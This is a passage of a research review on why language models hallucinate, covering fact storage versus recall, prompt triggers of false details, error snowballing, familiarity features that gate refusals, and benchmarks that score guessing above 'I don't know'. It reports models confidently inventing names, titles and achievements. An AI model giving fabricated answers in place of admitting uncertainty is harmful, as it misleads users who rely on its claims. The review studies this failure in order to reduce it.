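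Ye and colleagues also wrote questions about people and things whose names appear exactly once in OLMo 2's training text. The models got 54–68% of these right, compared with 87–92% for the most frequent names. A single mention therefore seems to help the models answer, although the questions about rare names and those about later events may differ in difficulty. The researchers searched for exact names, so they could have missed mentions under other spellings.

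### Completing a fact from its original context

Better evidence for retrieval failure comes from tests that make the model produce the answer itself. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the article's text up to the answer, typically about 100 words, and having it complete the sentence or answer a question. They checked whether it could recall the fact by asking four ordinary questions without that text.

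The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts by this test. Without reasoning first, they still couldn't recall 25–33% of them. The difference was largest for rare facts, which Calderon and colleagues took from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages:

| Gemini 3 Pro | Least visited pages | Most visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
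| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |

When models trained to reason were allowed to reason before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall, but only 5–20% of the facts they had not stored. None of the questions needed several steps of logic, so the reasoning probably helped the models find facts they already held.

But the definitions exaggerate the gap. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as recalled only if it passed all four. The surrounding text may also have made some answers easier to guess, although the researchers tried to exclude facts a reader could guess.

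Larger models stored more of the facts. The share that a model had neither stored nor otherwise got right fell from 85% for the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. Missing knowledge is still the main problem for small models. Large models seem to have stored nearly all of these facts, but the facts came from Wikipedia, which is among the most widely copied sources on the web. A paper that nobody cites is far more obscure than a little-visited Wikipedia page, so we can't conclude from these results that GPT-4o has stored that paper's authors.

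### A sign of familiarity before the first name

Zhong and colleagues also looked for signs of a paper's fame in the internal activity of two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. They trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to estimate the paper's citation count on a logarithmic scale from the activity at the last token of the prompt, before the language model had written any names.

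For Qwen, the estimates accounted for 62% of the variation in citations, and for Mistral, 59%. A program given only the title's text accounted for 13%. The models therefore contain much more information about how well known a paper is than the wording of its title provides.

Qwen's error on authors was 0.84 even for the tenth of papers that its activity marked as best known, which averaged about 2,400 citations. For the least known tenth it was 0.99. A model can therefore recognise a paper while having very little information about who wrote it, which is another reason to be careful with the multiple-choice results.

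To test whether this activity affects the answers, the researchers took 50 papers per model that the model normally handled well, and shifted its activity towards the pattern typical of papers whose authors it invented. The error rose from 10% to 70% in Qwen and from 36% to 82% in Mistral. Random shifts of the same size raised the error to 30–48% in Qwen and 48–52% in Mistral, so only the excess over those figures is due to the direction of the shift. A shift based on citation counts instead of the models' own mistakes raised the error to 58% and 64%.

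Shifting the activity in the opposite direction did not help the models name authors they had missed. This would be expected if the models had never stored the names, but such a crude change might also fail to retrieve a stored name. Zhong and colleagues do not claim that this signal causes the original errors.

### Counting mentions in the training text

When a model's training data is public, researchers can count how often a fact appears in it instead of relying on substitutes such as citation counts. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on factual questions rose with the number of training documents relevant to the question. Later studies refine this link between rarity and error.

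Direct counts also show where substitutes such as Wikipedia page views are unreliable. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in 7.4 trillion tokens of training text. Half were among the rarest in a larger sample and half among the most frequent. Page views had a correlation of 0.76 with the counts across all 2,000, but only 0.10 among the rare half. Calderon and colleagues used page views to pick out rare facts. Page views can separate rare subjects from frequent ones, but they are little help in ranking the rare ones. Citation counts may have the same weakness.

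Counts of word sequences in the training data are also a weak guide to which answers will be wrong. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, counted how often the word sequences in a question appear in the 1.3-trillion-token corpus used to train the RedPajama models. On general-knowledge questions, these counts predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The probability that the model gave to its own answer was a better predictor, and adding the counts to it usually brought only a small improvement.

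For example, one question they discuss gives the Communist Manifesto's publication date and asks who wrote it. The date includes the sequence "on Feb 21", which appears tens of thousands of times in the corpus and has nothing to do with Marx and Engels. Longer sequences are more specific, but many are missing from the corpus, including 44% of the five-token sequences in one set of questions. It makes more sense to count how often the fact itself appears. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) does this approximately, by counting the sentences that contain both names a fact connects.

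Even that count would not explain why a model accepts a fact in one order and rejects it in the other. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version of OLMo 2 accepted that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego. The researchers tested the 32-billion-parameter version on about 1,000 married couples in which one person's name appears at least 100,000 times in an open training corpus and the other's at most 1,000 times. The model recognised 70.9% of the marriages when the question put the famous person first and 45.0% when it put the obscure person first. When both people were famous, the order made no significant difference.

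He and colleagues suggest that writers usually mention the famous person first, so the model has seen more sentences in that order. The model may instead say yes more readily when a question opens with a famous name. The recognition rates cover only true marriages, so telling the two explanations apart would require asking about false marriages in both orders as well.

Calderon and colleagues found a similar result that a bias towards saying yes can't explain, because their models had to supply the missing name. For facts it had stored, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of questions that followed the order of the original text and 74% of reversed ones. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models, which suggests that the models had learned the connection but could not always produce the name when the question was reversed.

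## A wrong singer and a replaced error: how a false detail is triggered and how it spreads

The rarity of a fact helps explain why a model gets it wrong, but which false detail the model gives instead can depend on other words in the prompt. In *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) had the open model OLMo-7B continue a text about a successful singer born in New York, and the model named singers born elsewhere. Adding a sentence such as "he never watched the Lion King" made it more likely to name Elton John. John wrote songs for that film, but he doesn't fit the text, because he was born near London and has presumably seen the film.

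After writing "El", the model could still have completed the name correctly, because the singer Elvis Crespo was born in New York. It instead continued with "ton John", which fitted the film but not the birthplace.

### Measuring an association

Sun and colleagues look for a trigger, which is a group of tokens in the prompt that makes a particular false detail more likely. The tokens have to appear in a certain order, but other words can stand between them. The strength of the association is

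Ψ(detail, trigger) = ln [P(detail in output | trigger in prompt) / P(detail in output)].

Ψ compares how often the detail appears when the prompt contains the trigger with how often it appears across all prompts. Suppose a model names Elton John in 1 of every 1,000 answers overall, but in 20 of every 1,000 when the prompt mentions *The Lion King*. Ψ is then ln 20, or about 3. It would be zero if mentioning the film made no difference.

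If triggers act independently, their values of Ψ add up. When the right and wrong answers are about equally common overall, the model gives the wrong answer if that answer has the higher total. If both totals are near zero, nothing in the prompt favours either answer and the choice is close to random, as with Mara Ellwick's birthday.

Independence is a strong assumption. In the example, a second trigger that raised the chance tenfold would bring it from 2% to 20%, and a third would bring it to 200%, which is impossible. "Singer" and "Lion King" overlap in what they suggest, so the sum only loosely describes competing associations and can't be used to calculate real probabilities.

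### Finding the trigger by changing everything else

Calculating Ψ exactly would require every prompt that users might write, so Sun and colleagues estimate it from variations of one prompt. Their program replaces random tokens with similar ones, so "born" may become "died" and "Samantha" may become "Stephanie". It uses 512 variations to estimate Ψ for each token of the original prompt and keeps the 20 tokens with the highest values. It then pairs each of these with every other token, keeps the 20 best pairs, and goes on to longer combinations.

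To test a trigger, the researchers kept its tokens and replaced the rest of the prompt with random tokens, words suggested by BERT or GPT-4o-mini, or a new sentence that ChatGPT wrote around the trigger. When the trigger made up half of the prompt, the same false detail came back 42.5% of the time in OLMo-7B and 46.5% in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Triggers from the best of the older methods they tried brought it back 27.5% and 19.8% of the time, respectively.

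In one case, researchers gave GPT-4o the address of a 2014 arXiv paper and asked for a summary, without web search. It instead described a much more famous paper from the same year, "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization". The trigger was mostly pieces of the address, including the digits for the year and month. GPT-4o named the Adam paper again when given a prompt about a cat jumping over the moon that ended with an address with different final digits.

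Part of a person's name can also trigger a false detail. OLMo-7B described Marie Alexandrine Becker, a Belgian poisoner, as a French writer born in Paris. The program traced "born" and "France" to the tokens "bio", "Marie" and "rine". The model also gave France as the birthplace of a "Marie Perrineau".

The scores overstate how often a fragment of a prompt leads to a falsehood, partly because the researchers selected, from each of seven sets of questions, the 100 prompts whose false details recurred most often. A test also counts as a success when the words of the false detail reappear in a true statement. When asked how many planets have the letter "l" in their names, Llama wrongly included Neptune. In one test of the trigger "planets contains letter", it listed planets. Neptune belonged in that list but still counted as the false detail. Llama's highest score, 86.8%, was on counting questions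 like this one.

### Comparing the triggers with the training text

OLMo-7B's training text is public, so Sun and colleagues could check whether the triggers reflect patterns in it. They searched a corpus of about 400 million documents, each 4,096 tokens long. For each trigger, they calculated how often the false detail follows in documents that contain the trigger's tokens in order. This share had a correlation of 0.72 with how often the trigger reproduced the detail in their tests, so it accounts for about half of the variation.

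The relation is strong, but common words may explain part of it. Unlike Ψ, the comparison with the corpus doesn't correct for how common a detail is. A word like "France" appears in many documents and many answers whatever comes before it, which would raise both numbers even without a specific link to the trigger. The researchers also didn't change the corpus, so they couldn't show that the co-occurrences caused the errors.

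In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) controlled how strongly surnames were associated with other attributes. They invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, such as birth city and employer, and linked surnames to particular values. A person had the value linked to their surname with probability ρ, and a random value otherwise. The researchers then trained models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on 10,000 of these people.

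As ρ increased, the models gave more confident false answers that matched the surname. Methods that look for uncertainty in a model's probabilities or internal activity became much worse at detecting these errors. The models also became less accurate about people in their training text, and larger models were no more resistant. Since the researchers changed only ρ, the association must have caused these effects.

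The models' confidence was partly justified. When ρ is 0.9, a guess based on the surname is right about nine times in ten, even for people the model has not encountered, so a well-calibrated model should be confident in it. In the remaining cases the model is wrong but equally confident, and nothing in the name distinguishes these people from the others. In the artificial biographies of Zucchet and colleagues, by contrast, names gave no clue to the answers.

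Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in released models, including GPT-5. For each factual question, they measured the overlap between the Wikipedia articles that mention the names in the question and those that mention the names in the model's answer. When the overlap was greater, the models reported more confidence and repeated the same answer more consistently, even when it was wrong. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's, because names that share articles are also more likely to have a real connection.

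Two facts with similar wording can compete in the same way. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports that each tenfold increase in the competing fact's popularity, relative to the one asked about, raises the rate of false answers by about the same number of percentage points.

### Removing attention

Attention lets "Lion King" affect a name several words later, so it is an obvious possible cause of the error. Sadi and colleagues tested Pythia models, which use attention, and Mamba models, which instead carry information forward in a running summary. Both families were trained on the same corpus.

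Pythia and Mamba, the two models with 2.8 billion parameters, each answered 3 of 200 hard questions correctly, and both gave false answers to 182 of them. This overlap is no more than chance would produce. Pythia gave 187 false answers and Mamba 195, so if their errors were unrelated, they would overlap on about 187 × 195 / 200 = 182 questions.

The architecture did matter when the prompt contained a falsehood. The researchers put a line such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney" in an otherwise true text of 9 or 31 lines, then asked for the capital. They did this with 111 facts and varied the line's position, which gave 666 questions per model.

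| Parameters (Pythia / Mamba) | Pythia repeated the falsehood | Mamba repeated the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million / 370 million | 97% | 64% |
| 1 billion / 790 million | 98% | 81% |
| 1.4 billion / 1.4 billion | 97% | 28% |
| 2.8 billion / 2.8 billion | 98% | 85% |

The difference remained when Sadi and colleagues counted only facts that both models in a pair had learned. But the prompt included an instruction to answer using only the text, so "Sydney" was the answer that followed the instruction. The experiment therefore shows that the attention models followed the prompt more closely, which is an advantage when the prompt is accurate. The two families also differ in ways other than attention, and Mamba's results show no steady trend with size. All these models are small by current standards and have had no post-training.

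### The snowball hypothesis

Once a model has written a false detail, that detail becomes part of the text it continues and can trigger more false details. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, proposed that an early mistake leads a model to make further false claims that it would otherwise reject. When they asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is prime, it answered no and gave the factors 13 and 745. The number is prime, and in a separate conversation GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor.

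GPT-4 and ChatGPT each answered 500 yes-or-no questions about primes, 500 about US senators and 500 about flight connections. A model can't reliably work out such answers in the single step it takes to produce one token. GPT-4 still began with "yes" or "no" 95.7% of the time, and ChatGPT 98.4%. GPT-4 was right on only 16.6% of the questions and ChatGPT on 39.9%.

The researchers then took the false claims from the models' explanations and asked the models about them separately. ChatGPT identified 67% of them as false and GPT-4 identified 87%. In a later version of the paper, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) added LLaMA2-70B-chat, which identified 94%. A model that tended to answer "no" would also do well on this check, because all the claims were false.

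Telling the models to think step by step eliminated the errors about senators and reduced those about primes to 10% or less, so many of the mistakes came from answering before working through the problem. The models could also reject most of their own explanations. This supports the view that a wrong first word can lead a model into further errors even when it has the information to answer correctly.

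### Replacing the first wrong fact

Sadi and colleagues tested this view on obscure factual questions. They collected 600 answers from three post-trained models and kept 111 in which a wrong fact led to further claims. For example, GPT-OSS-120B named the wrong engineer as the developer of Japan's first arc lamp, then added an employer and a city where he had demonstrated it. The researchers replaced the name with the right one, Ichisuke Fujioka, and had the model continue from there. In a second version, they used another wrong name, "Shoichi Tanaka".

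Inserting the right fact reduced the share of answers with a later error from 92.5% to 48.1%, excluding five items on which the model refused to continue. Inserting a different wrong fact worked about as well. On the 97 items where the models continued after both replacements, 54.6% of answers had no later errors after the right fact, compared with 60.8% after the wrong one. Chance could easily produce this difference. Shorter answers don't explain the improvement, since the text after the replaced fact had a median length of 28 or 29 words in every version.

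When the researchers asked each question again on its own, the models answered only 2 of the 111 correctly, so on these questions they were not withholding correct answers they could otherwise give.

This doesn't refute the snowball hypothesis, because the two studies tested different things. Zhang and colleagues asked about the later claims, such as whether 13 is a factor of 9677. Sadi and colleagues repeated the original question, which the models had already answered wrongly with no earlier mistake to influence them. A model that can't correctly answer who developed the lamp might still identify as false its own claim that the engineer it named worked for a particular company. Sadi and colleagues didn't test this, and they accept that an earlier mistake could lead a model to answer wrongly on questions it can otherwise answer correctly.

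The way they selected the answers could also explain some of the improvement. They included an answer only if the model had built further claims on its wrong fact. Replacing that fact produces a new continuation, and some new continuations would contain fewer errors by chance. Rewording the wrong fact without changing its meaning would have been a useful control. If that also halved the later errors, replacing the fact would explain little of the improvement.

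The sample is also small. ALLaM-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, gave 72 of the 111 answers. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model, gave only 18, so its improvement may be due to chance.

### Where errors spread

An error can also have little effect on the text that follows. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people. They then put a falsehood into the first sentence of each, such as changing Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and had the model write the rest again. The share of accurate claims went from 92.0% to 91.5% in the second sentence, and from 90.8% to 91.2% across all the text after the first sentence.

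Longer biographies were less accurate, with 94.5% of claims supported at about 100 words and 90.5% at about 500. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model running out of facts it can reliably reproduce. Accuracy fell more when GPT-4o kept writing about one subject than when it wrote about several.

Errors are more likely to spread when the text that follows has to support the false detail. If an answer begins with the false claim that 9677 is not prime, an explanation has to supply factors that don't exist. A wrong birth date for Ford, by contrast, has little bearing on which films he made.

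Past mistakes can also make a model less accurate on a task that needs no stored facts. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a number for each word in a list and had them keep a running total as the words came up. The researchers then inserted wrong totals into the conversation. The more they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even though the scoring checked only whether the model had added the latest number correctly.

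Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason before answering did not. Errors may therefore spread less in current models than results from ChatGPT and the original GPT-4 suggest. But reasoning may not stop errors from spreading in factual answers. Qwen3.6-27B, one of the three models whose answers Sadi and colleagues edited, also reasons first. It made later errors in all 19 of its original answers that could be compared, and in 8 after the researchers inserted the right fact.

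### Reasoning against learned associations

A model can also fail to use facts it knows when no earlier mistake is in the way. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (July 2026), Hu, Tong and colleagues present a test of 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both people, then a fact that rules one out. One example describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and offers Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as answers. A model that follows the usual association would wrongly choose Einstein.

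The researchers also asked the model separately about the deciding fact for each scientist. The table shows error rates with less and more reasoning, and the share of errors the model made even though it answered both separate questions correctly.

| Model | Errors, less reasoning | Errors, more reasoning | Both facts known, less reasoning | Both facts known, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
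| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% | 60.7% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% | 55.1% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3.1% | 78.1% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% | 57.6% | 53.0% |

The last two columns make knowledge look less useful than it is, because the models knew both facts for most of the questions. With less reasoning, Claude was wrong on 19.0% of the questions where it knew both facts and 39.7% of the others. Knowing the facts helped but did not ensure that the model used them. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning level produced no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%.

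Hu and colleagues propose that a frequent association from training outweighs the deciding fact. They support this with a theorem in which the model favors the more frequent association, but the theorem assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative plausibility of the two candidates. This assumption rules out any influence from the deciding fact, so the theorem describes what happens if the fact has no effect but doesn't explain why it would have none.

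The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions, yet every model made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest, so a simple preference for famous names doesn't fit the results. The researchers suspect that narrower associations, such as between a scientist and an award or institution, cause the errors. They couldn't check this because the developers have not published the training text.

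They also wrote 500 questions about everyday choices, each containing the information needed to decide. A related example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. On the 500 questions, the error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek without reasoning. Gemini's low rate on the scientist questions is harder to interpret, because the researchers used Gemini to help write them.

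Each question in both sets offers two answers, one of which is right. The questions show that a model can choose the wrong answer even when it has the information it needs, but they don't test what it does when asked for a name or date it never learned.

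## Known and unknown names: why a model answers instead of declining

A model that has never learned a fact can still avoid a false answer by declining to answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, does this when a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays. Batkin is an invented name, and the model apologises and replies that it can't find a record of him. When the same model continues the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, it writes "Pickleball".

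In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how the network produces the apology. They replaced part of the network with a substitute that is easier to interpret, built from 30 million features, many of which become active for one recognisable concept. They then tracked which features raised or lowered the activity of others.

### A refusal that is on by default

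The question about Batkin activates sports features, which push the model towards naming a sport. The chat format also activates a group of features that Lindsey and colleagues label "can't answer", which push the model towards an apology. The "can't answer" features seem to activate for any question from a user. The tokens of Batkin's name strengthen them by activating features for unfamiliar names. Nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features, so the model apologizes instead of naming a sport.

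Michael Jordan's name activates features specific to him, which activate more general features for known people and known answers. The general features suppress the "can't answer" group, so the sports features determine the reply and the model answers "Basketball".

On this account, the network declines to answer unless something in the question is familiar enough to prevent the refusal, so it doesn't have to detect that the name Batkin is unfamiliar.

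The researchers tested the account by changing the features directly. When they boosted the known-answer features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features during the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". (The prompt had asked for a one-word answer.)

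Other interventions were less successful. Boosting the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity to have much effect. Lindsey and colleagues take this to mean they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method also satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. The evidence for the circuit is good on these prompts, but the study doesn't measure how many of Haiku's refusals depend on it.

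### A familiar researcher and someone else's paper

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one.

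Batson's name activated none of the known-answer features. Karpathy's activated several, though more weakly than Jordan's had, and they partly suppressed the "can't answer" features. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to weaken the refusal, but the model had not retrieved one of his papers. Once it began to answer, it had to produce a title, and the title of a famous deep learning paper was plausible. When the researchers strongly suppressed the known-answer features, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined.

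This intervention is good evidence that recognising the name contributed to the false answer. Karpathy has written several widely cited papers, though, so the model may have stored a title and failed to retrieve it, as often happens with facts from little-visited Wikipedia pages. Whether or not it had stored one, the features that blocked the refusal responded to the person, not to the fact the user wanted.

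### Matching features in other models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in two of Google's Gemma 2 models and reproduced the result in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each model for attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the cases in between.

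They then used a sparse autoencoder to find features active at the last token of each name, and gave each feature a score:

separation = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it.

A feature with a score of 1 would respond to every unknown name and to no known one. For features that detect known names, they reversed the subtraction. The best features of both kinds were in the middle layers and worked for all four entity types. In Gemma 2 2B, the best "unknown" feature responded to "Wilson Brown", a player who doesn't exist, and to "20 Angry Men", "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The best "known" feature responded to LeBron James, "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine".

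Ferrando and colleagues also tested the models on 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoffs. These activated the "unknown" features more often and the "known" features less often. A model may therefore treat such songs much like invented ones.

Boosting the "unknown" feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B made it decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. When the researchers edited the model's parameters so that no layer could produce that feature's pattern, the model refused much less often. Boosting the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama. As in the Haiku study, the boosts were large, about twice the normal size of the activity in those layers.

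The researchers found these features in the base model, but the same features controlled refusals in the chat model. It seems that pretraining produces a signal of familiarity and post-training connects it to a new behaviour.

The same features also affect recall. In Gemma, the late attention layers that retrieve facts about a name attended less to unknown names, and boosting the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to known ones. If this feature activates by mistake on a known name, it could therefore make a model worse at retrieving facts it has stored.

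The definition of a known entity allows for errors like the one about Karpathy. A player counts as known if the model gives his birthplace and team correctly, even if it has never learned his birthday. Ferrando and colleagues looked separately for features that predict whether an answer will be right. The best such feature in an earlier Gemma chat model had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it responds to phrases about undisclosed or undetermined information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

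### Recognising an athlete and getting the facts right

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured familiarity and accuracy on the same names. Bielik is a family of Polish language models. Brzezinka asked four of them, in Polish, to say in one sentence who each of 126 athletes was. A third of the athletes were famous, a third real but obscure, and a third invented.

Before the model wrote anything, Brzezinka measured how its activity was distributed over the neurons of a layer. If neuron i has activation aᵢ, its share is pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ², and one measure of concentration is

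Σᵢ pᵢ².

This sum is 0.1 if 10 neurons share the activity equally and 0.001 if 1,000 do. A second measure is the entropy of the same shares, which is higher when the activity is more spread out. Activity was generally more concentrated for famous names. The table shows how well the better of the two measures separated famous athletes from invented ones. It also shows for how many of the 42 famous athletes all five of a model's answers were right.

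| Parameters | Famous or invented (AUROC) | All answers right, strict marking | All answers right, lenient marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.946 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.984 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 0.957 | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 0.972 | 19 | 33 |

An AUROC of 0.946 means that if we pick one famous and one invented athlete at random, the measure ranks them correctly 94.6% of the time. Choosing the best layer and measure for each model inflates these scores, but the same procedure with shuffled labels rarely gave more than about 0.71. The measures separated famous athletes from real but obscure ones just as well (0.97–1.00), so the result isn't explained by invented names looking odd. They were worse at separating obscure athletes from invented ones (0.70–0.82). A low reading therefore indicates that a name is unfamiliar to the model, but is weak evidence that the person doesn't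 exist.

The familiarity signal in the smallest model separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, yet under strict marking the model didn't get all five answers right for any athlete. Small models usually identified the person correctly and then added an invented achievement, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. Some of the strict failures were answers cut off by a length limit, which the lenient marking didn't penalize. Accuracy rose steeply with model size under both kinds of marking.

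Among the famous athletes alone, concentration did little to predict which ones a model would get wrong. Its AUROC for the 11-billion-parameter model was 0.68, about the same as that of the model's uncertainty over its first word (0.70). Checking whether five answers agreed gave a higher AUROC, 0.78–0.87 in the three larger models, but the figures are not comparable because that test also included the obscure and invented athletes, which made it easier.

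Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, found a related division among the features of Llama 3.1 8B when it answered multiple-choice questions. Compared with confident, correct answers, 700 features were more active only when the model was unsure, 255 only when it was wrong, and 102 in both cases. Suppressing single features linked only to wrong answers hardly changed the model's accuracy, so these features seem to accompany errors without causing them.

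### Why recognition doesn't always lead to refusal

The Bielik models almost never acted on their familiarity signal. An audit of all 2,520 answers about athletes found two refusals and one hedged answer, although 1,680 of the answers were about obscure or invented people. Both refusals came from the largest model.

The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged the models from declining, but it didn't rule out declining. Given the same prompts, Google's Gemma-4-12B declined all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the 42 obscure ones, and seven of the famous ones.

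A follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), shifted Gemma's activity along the line between its average patterns for famous and unfamiliar athletes. Pushing it towards the unfamiliar pattern raised the refusal rate for famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing it towards the famous pattern cut the refusal rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model fluently made up biographies instead. Random shifts of the same size never produced a refusal and often garbled the text.

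The familiarity pattern can therefore control whether Gemma declines. Whether it normally does so is less certain, because Brzezinka applied the shift throughout the answer and calculated it from the same athletes used in the test.

Three other models in the follow-up, including the largest Bielik, produced no refusals in 1,600 answers each, but a probe distinguished real names from invented ones in all three, with an AUROC of 0.86–0.93. Post-training is the most likely reason for the difference in refusals. Google's report on the earlier Gemma 2 models, which Ferrando and colleagues quote, describes training on examples that encourage refusals to reduce hallucinations. The models also differ in other ways, so post-training one base model with and without such examples would be a cleaner test.

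Even Gemma doesn't decline based on familiarity alone. It declined 52–64% of the time for real athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3% for real cities. Brzezinka interprets this as a learned caution about biographies. When Gemma did answer, it was still unreliable, giving mostly correct answers for only 13 of 149 entities. Most of the 149 were little known, so the error rate would be lower for the subjects people usually ask about.

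### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

Post-training could stop the guessing that the birthday theorem predicts, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to do this thoroughly, because the tests they compete on reward guessing. The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks, including graduate-level science questions and software repairs. Nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented details.

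Suppose a right answer scores 1 and anything else, including declining, scores 0. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so a guess never scores worse than declining and scores better on average whenever p is above 0. For example, a random date for Mara Ellwick's birthday has an expected score of 1/365.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A right answer still scores 1 and "I don't know" scores 0, but a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points, and the expected score for answering is

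p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3.

This is above zero only when p is above 0.75, so the best policy is to answer when the model is more than 75% sure and decline otherwise. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score, right-or-wrong marking | Expected score, 3-point penalty | Better choice with the penalty |
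|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −2.99 | Decline |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 | Decline |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Answer |

Patel and colleagues showed how much the marking can matter. Llama got 62% of their multiple-choice questions right when it answered all of them. When the researchers used three internal features to decide which questions it should skip, it answered 53% of them and got 81% of those right.

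Per 100 questions, skipping reduced wrong answers from 38 to about 10 and right answers from 62 to about 43. If each right answer earned one point and wrong answers lost nothing, the score would fall from 62 to about 43. If each wrong answer also lost three points, the score would rise from −52 to about +13.

Some exams for people already penalise wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance tests and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the question, because the right amount of caution depends on the penalty. A model that doesn't know the penalty can't tell how many errors to risk for more correct answers, and developers would disagree about the best balance. Kalai and colleagues also want to change the main benchmarks, since a separate hallucination test would have little influence if a model lost points everywhere else for declining.

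The arithmetic shows convincingly that right-or-wrong tests favour guessing. How much of current models' behaviour this explains is less clear, because the paper includes no experiment comparing models trained under different marking schemes. Developers can also choose to reward refusals in training regardless of how public benchmarks score them, as Google did with Gemma 2.

A penalty also works as intended only if a model can judge how likely it is to be right. The Bielik results suggest that this is difficult, because it was much easier to tell from the models' activity whether they were familiar with a name than whether their answers were accurate. A model trained with such a penalty might learn to decline questions about obscure athletes but still invent championships for famous ones.

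### Errors and abstentions in recent models

Accuracy figures alone don't show when a model avoids errors by declining, as Claude Opus 4.8 did with 52.1% of the requests for references. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 70.2% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, and scored 70.8% on AA-Omniscience, which covers 42 economically important areas. The other 30% or so could be mostly wrong answers or mostly refusals. For a third test, which used facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when its makers collected them, the summary gives an error rate of 12.1%, the lowest of the models compared.

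AA-Omniscience also gives each model a "non-hallucination rate". This rate leaves out the questions the model gets right and depends on how often it answers the rest wrongly instead of declining or admitting ignorance. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on this test for accuracy but fifteenth for its non-hallucination rate.

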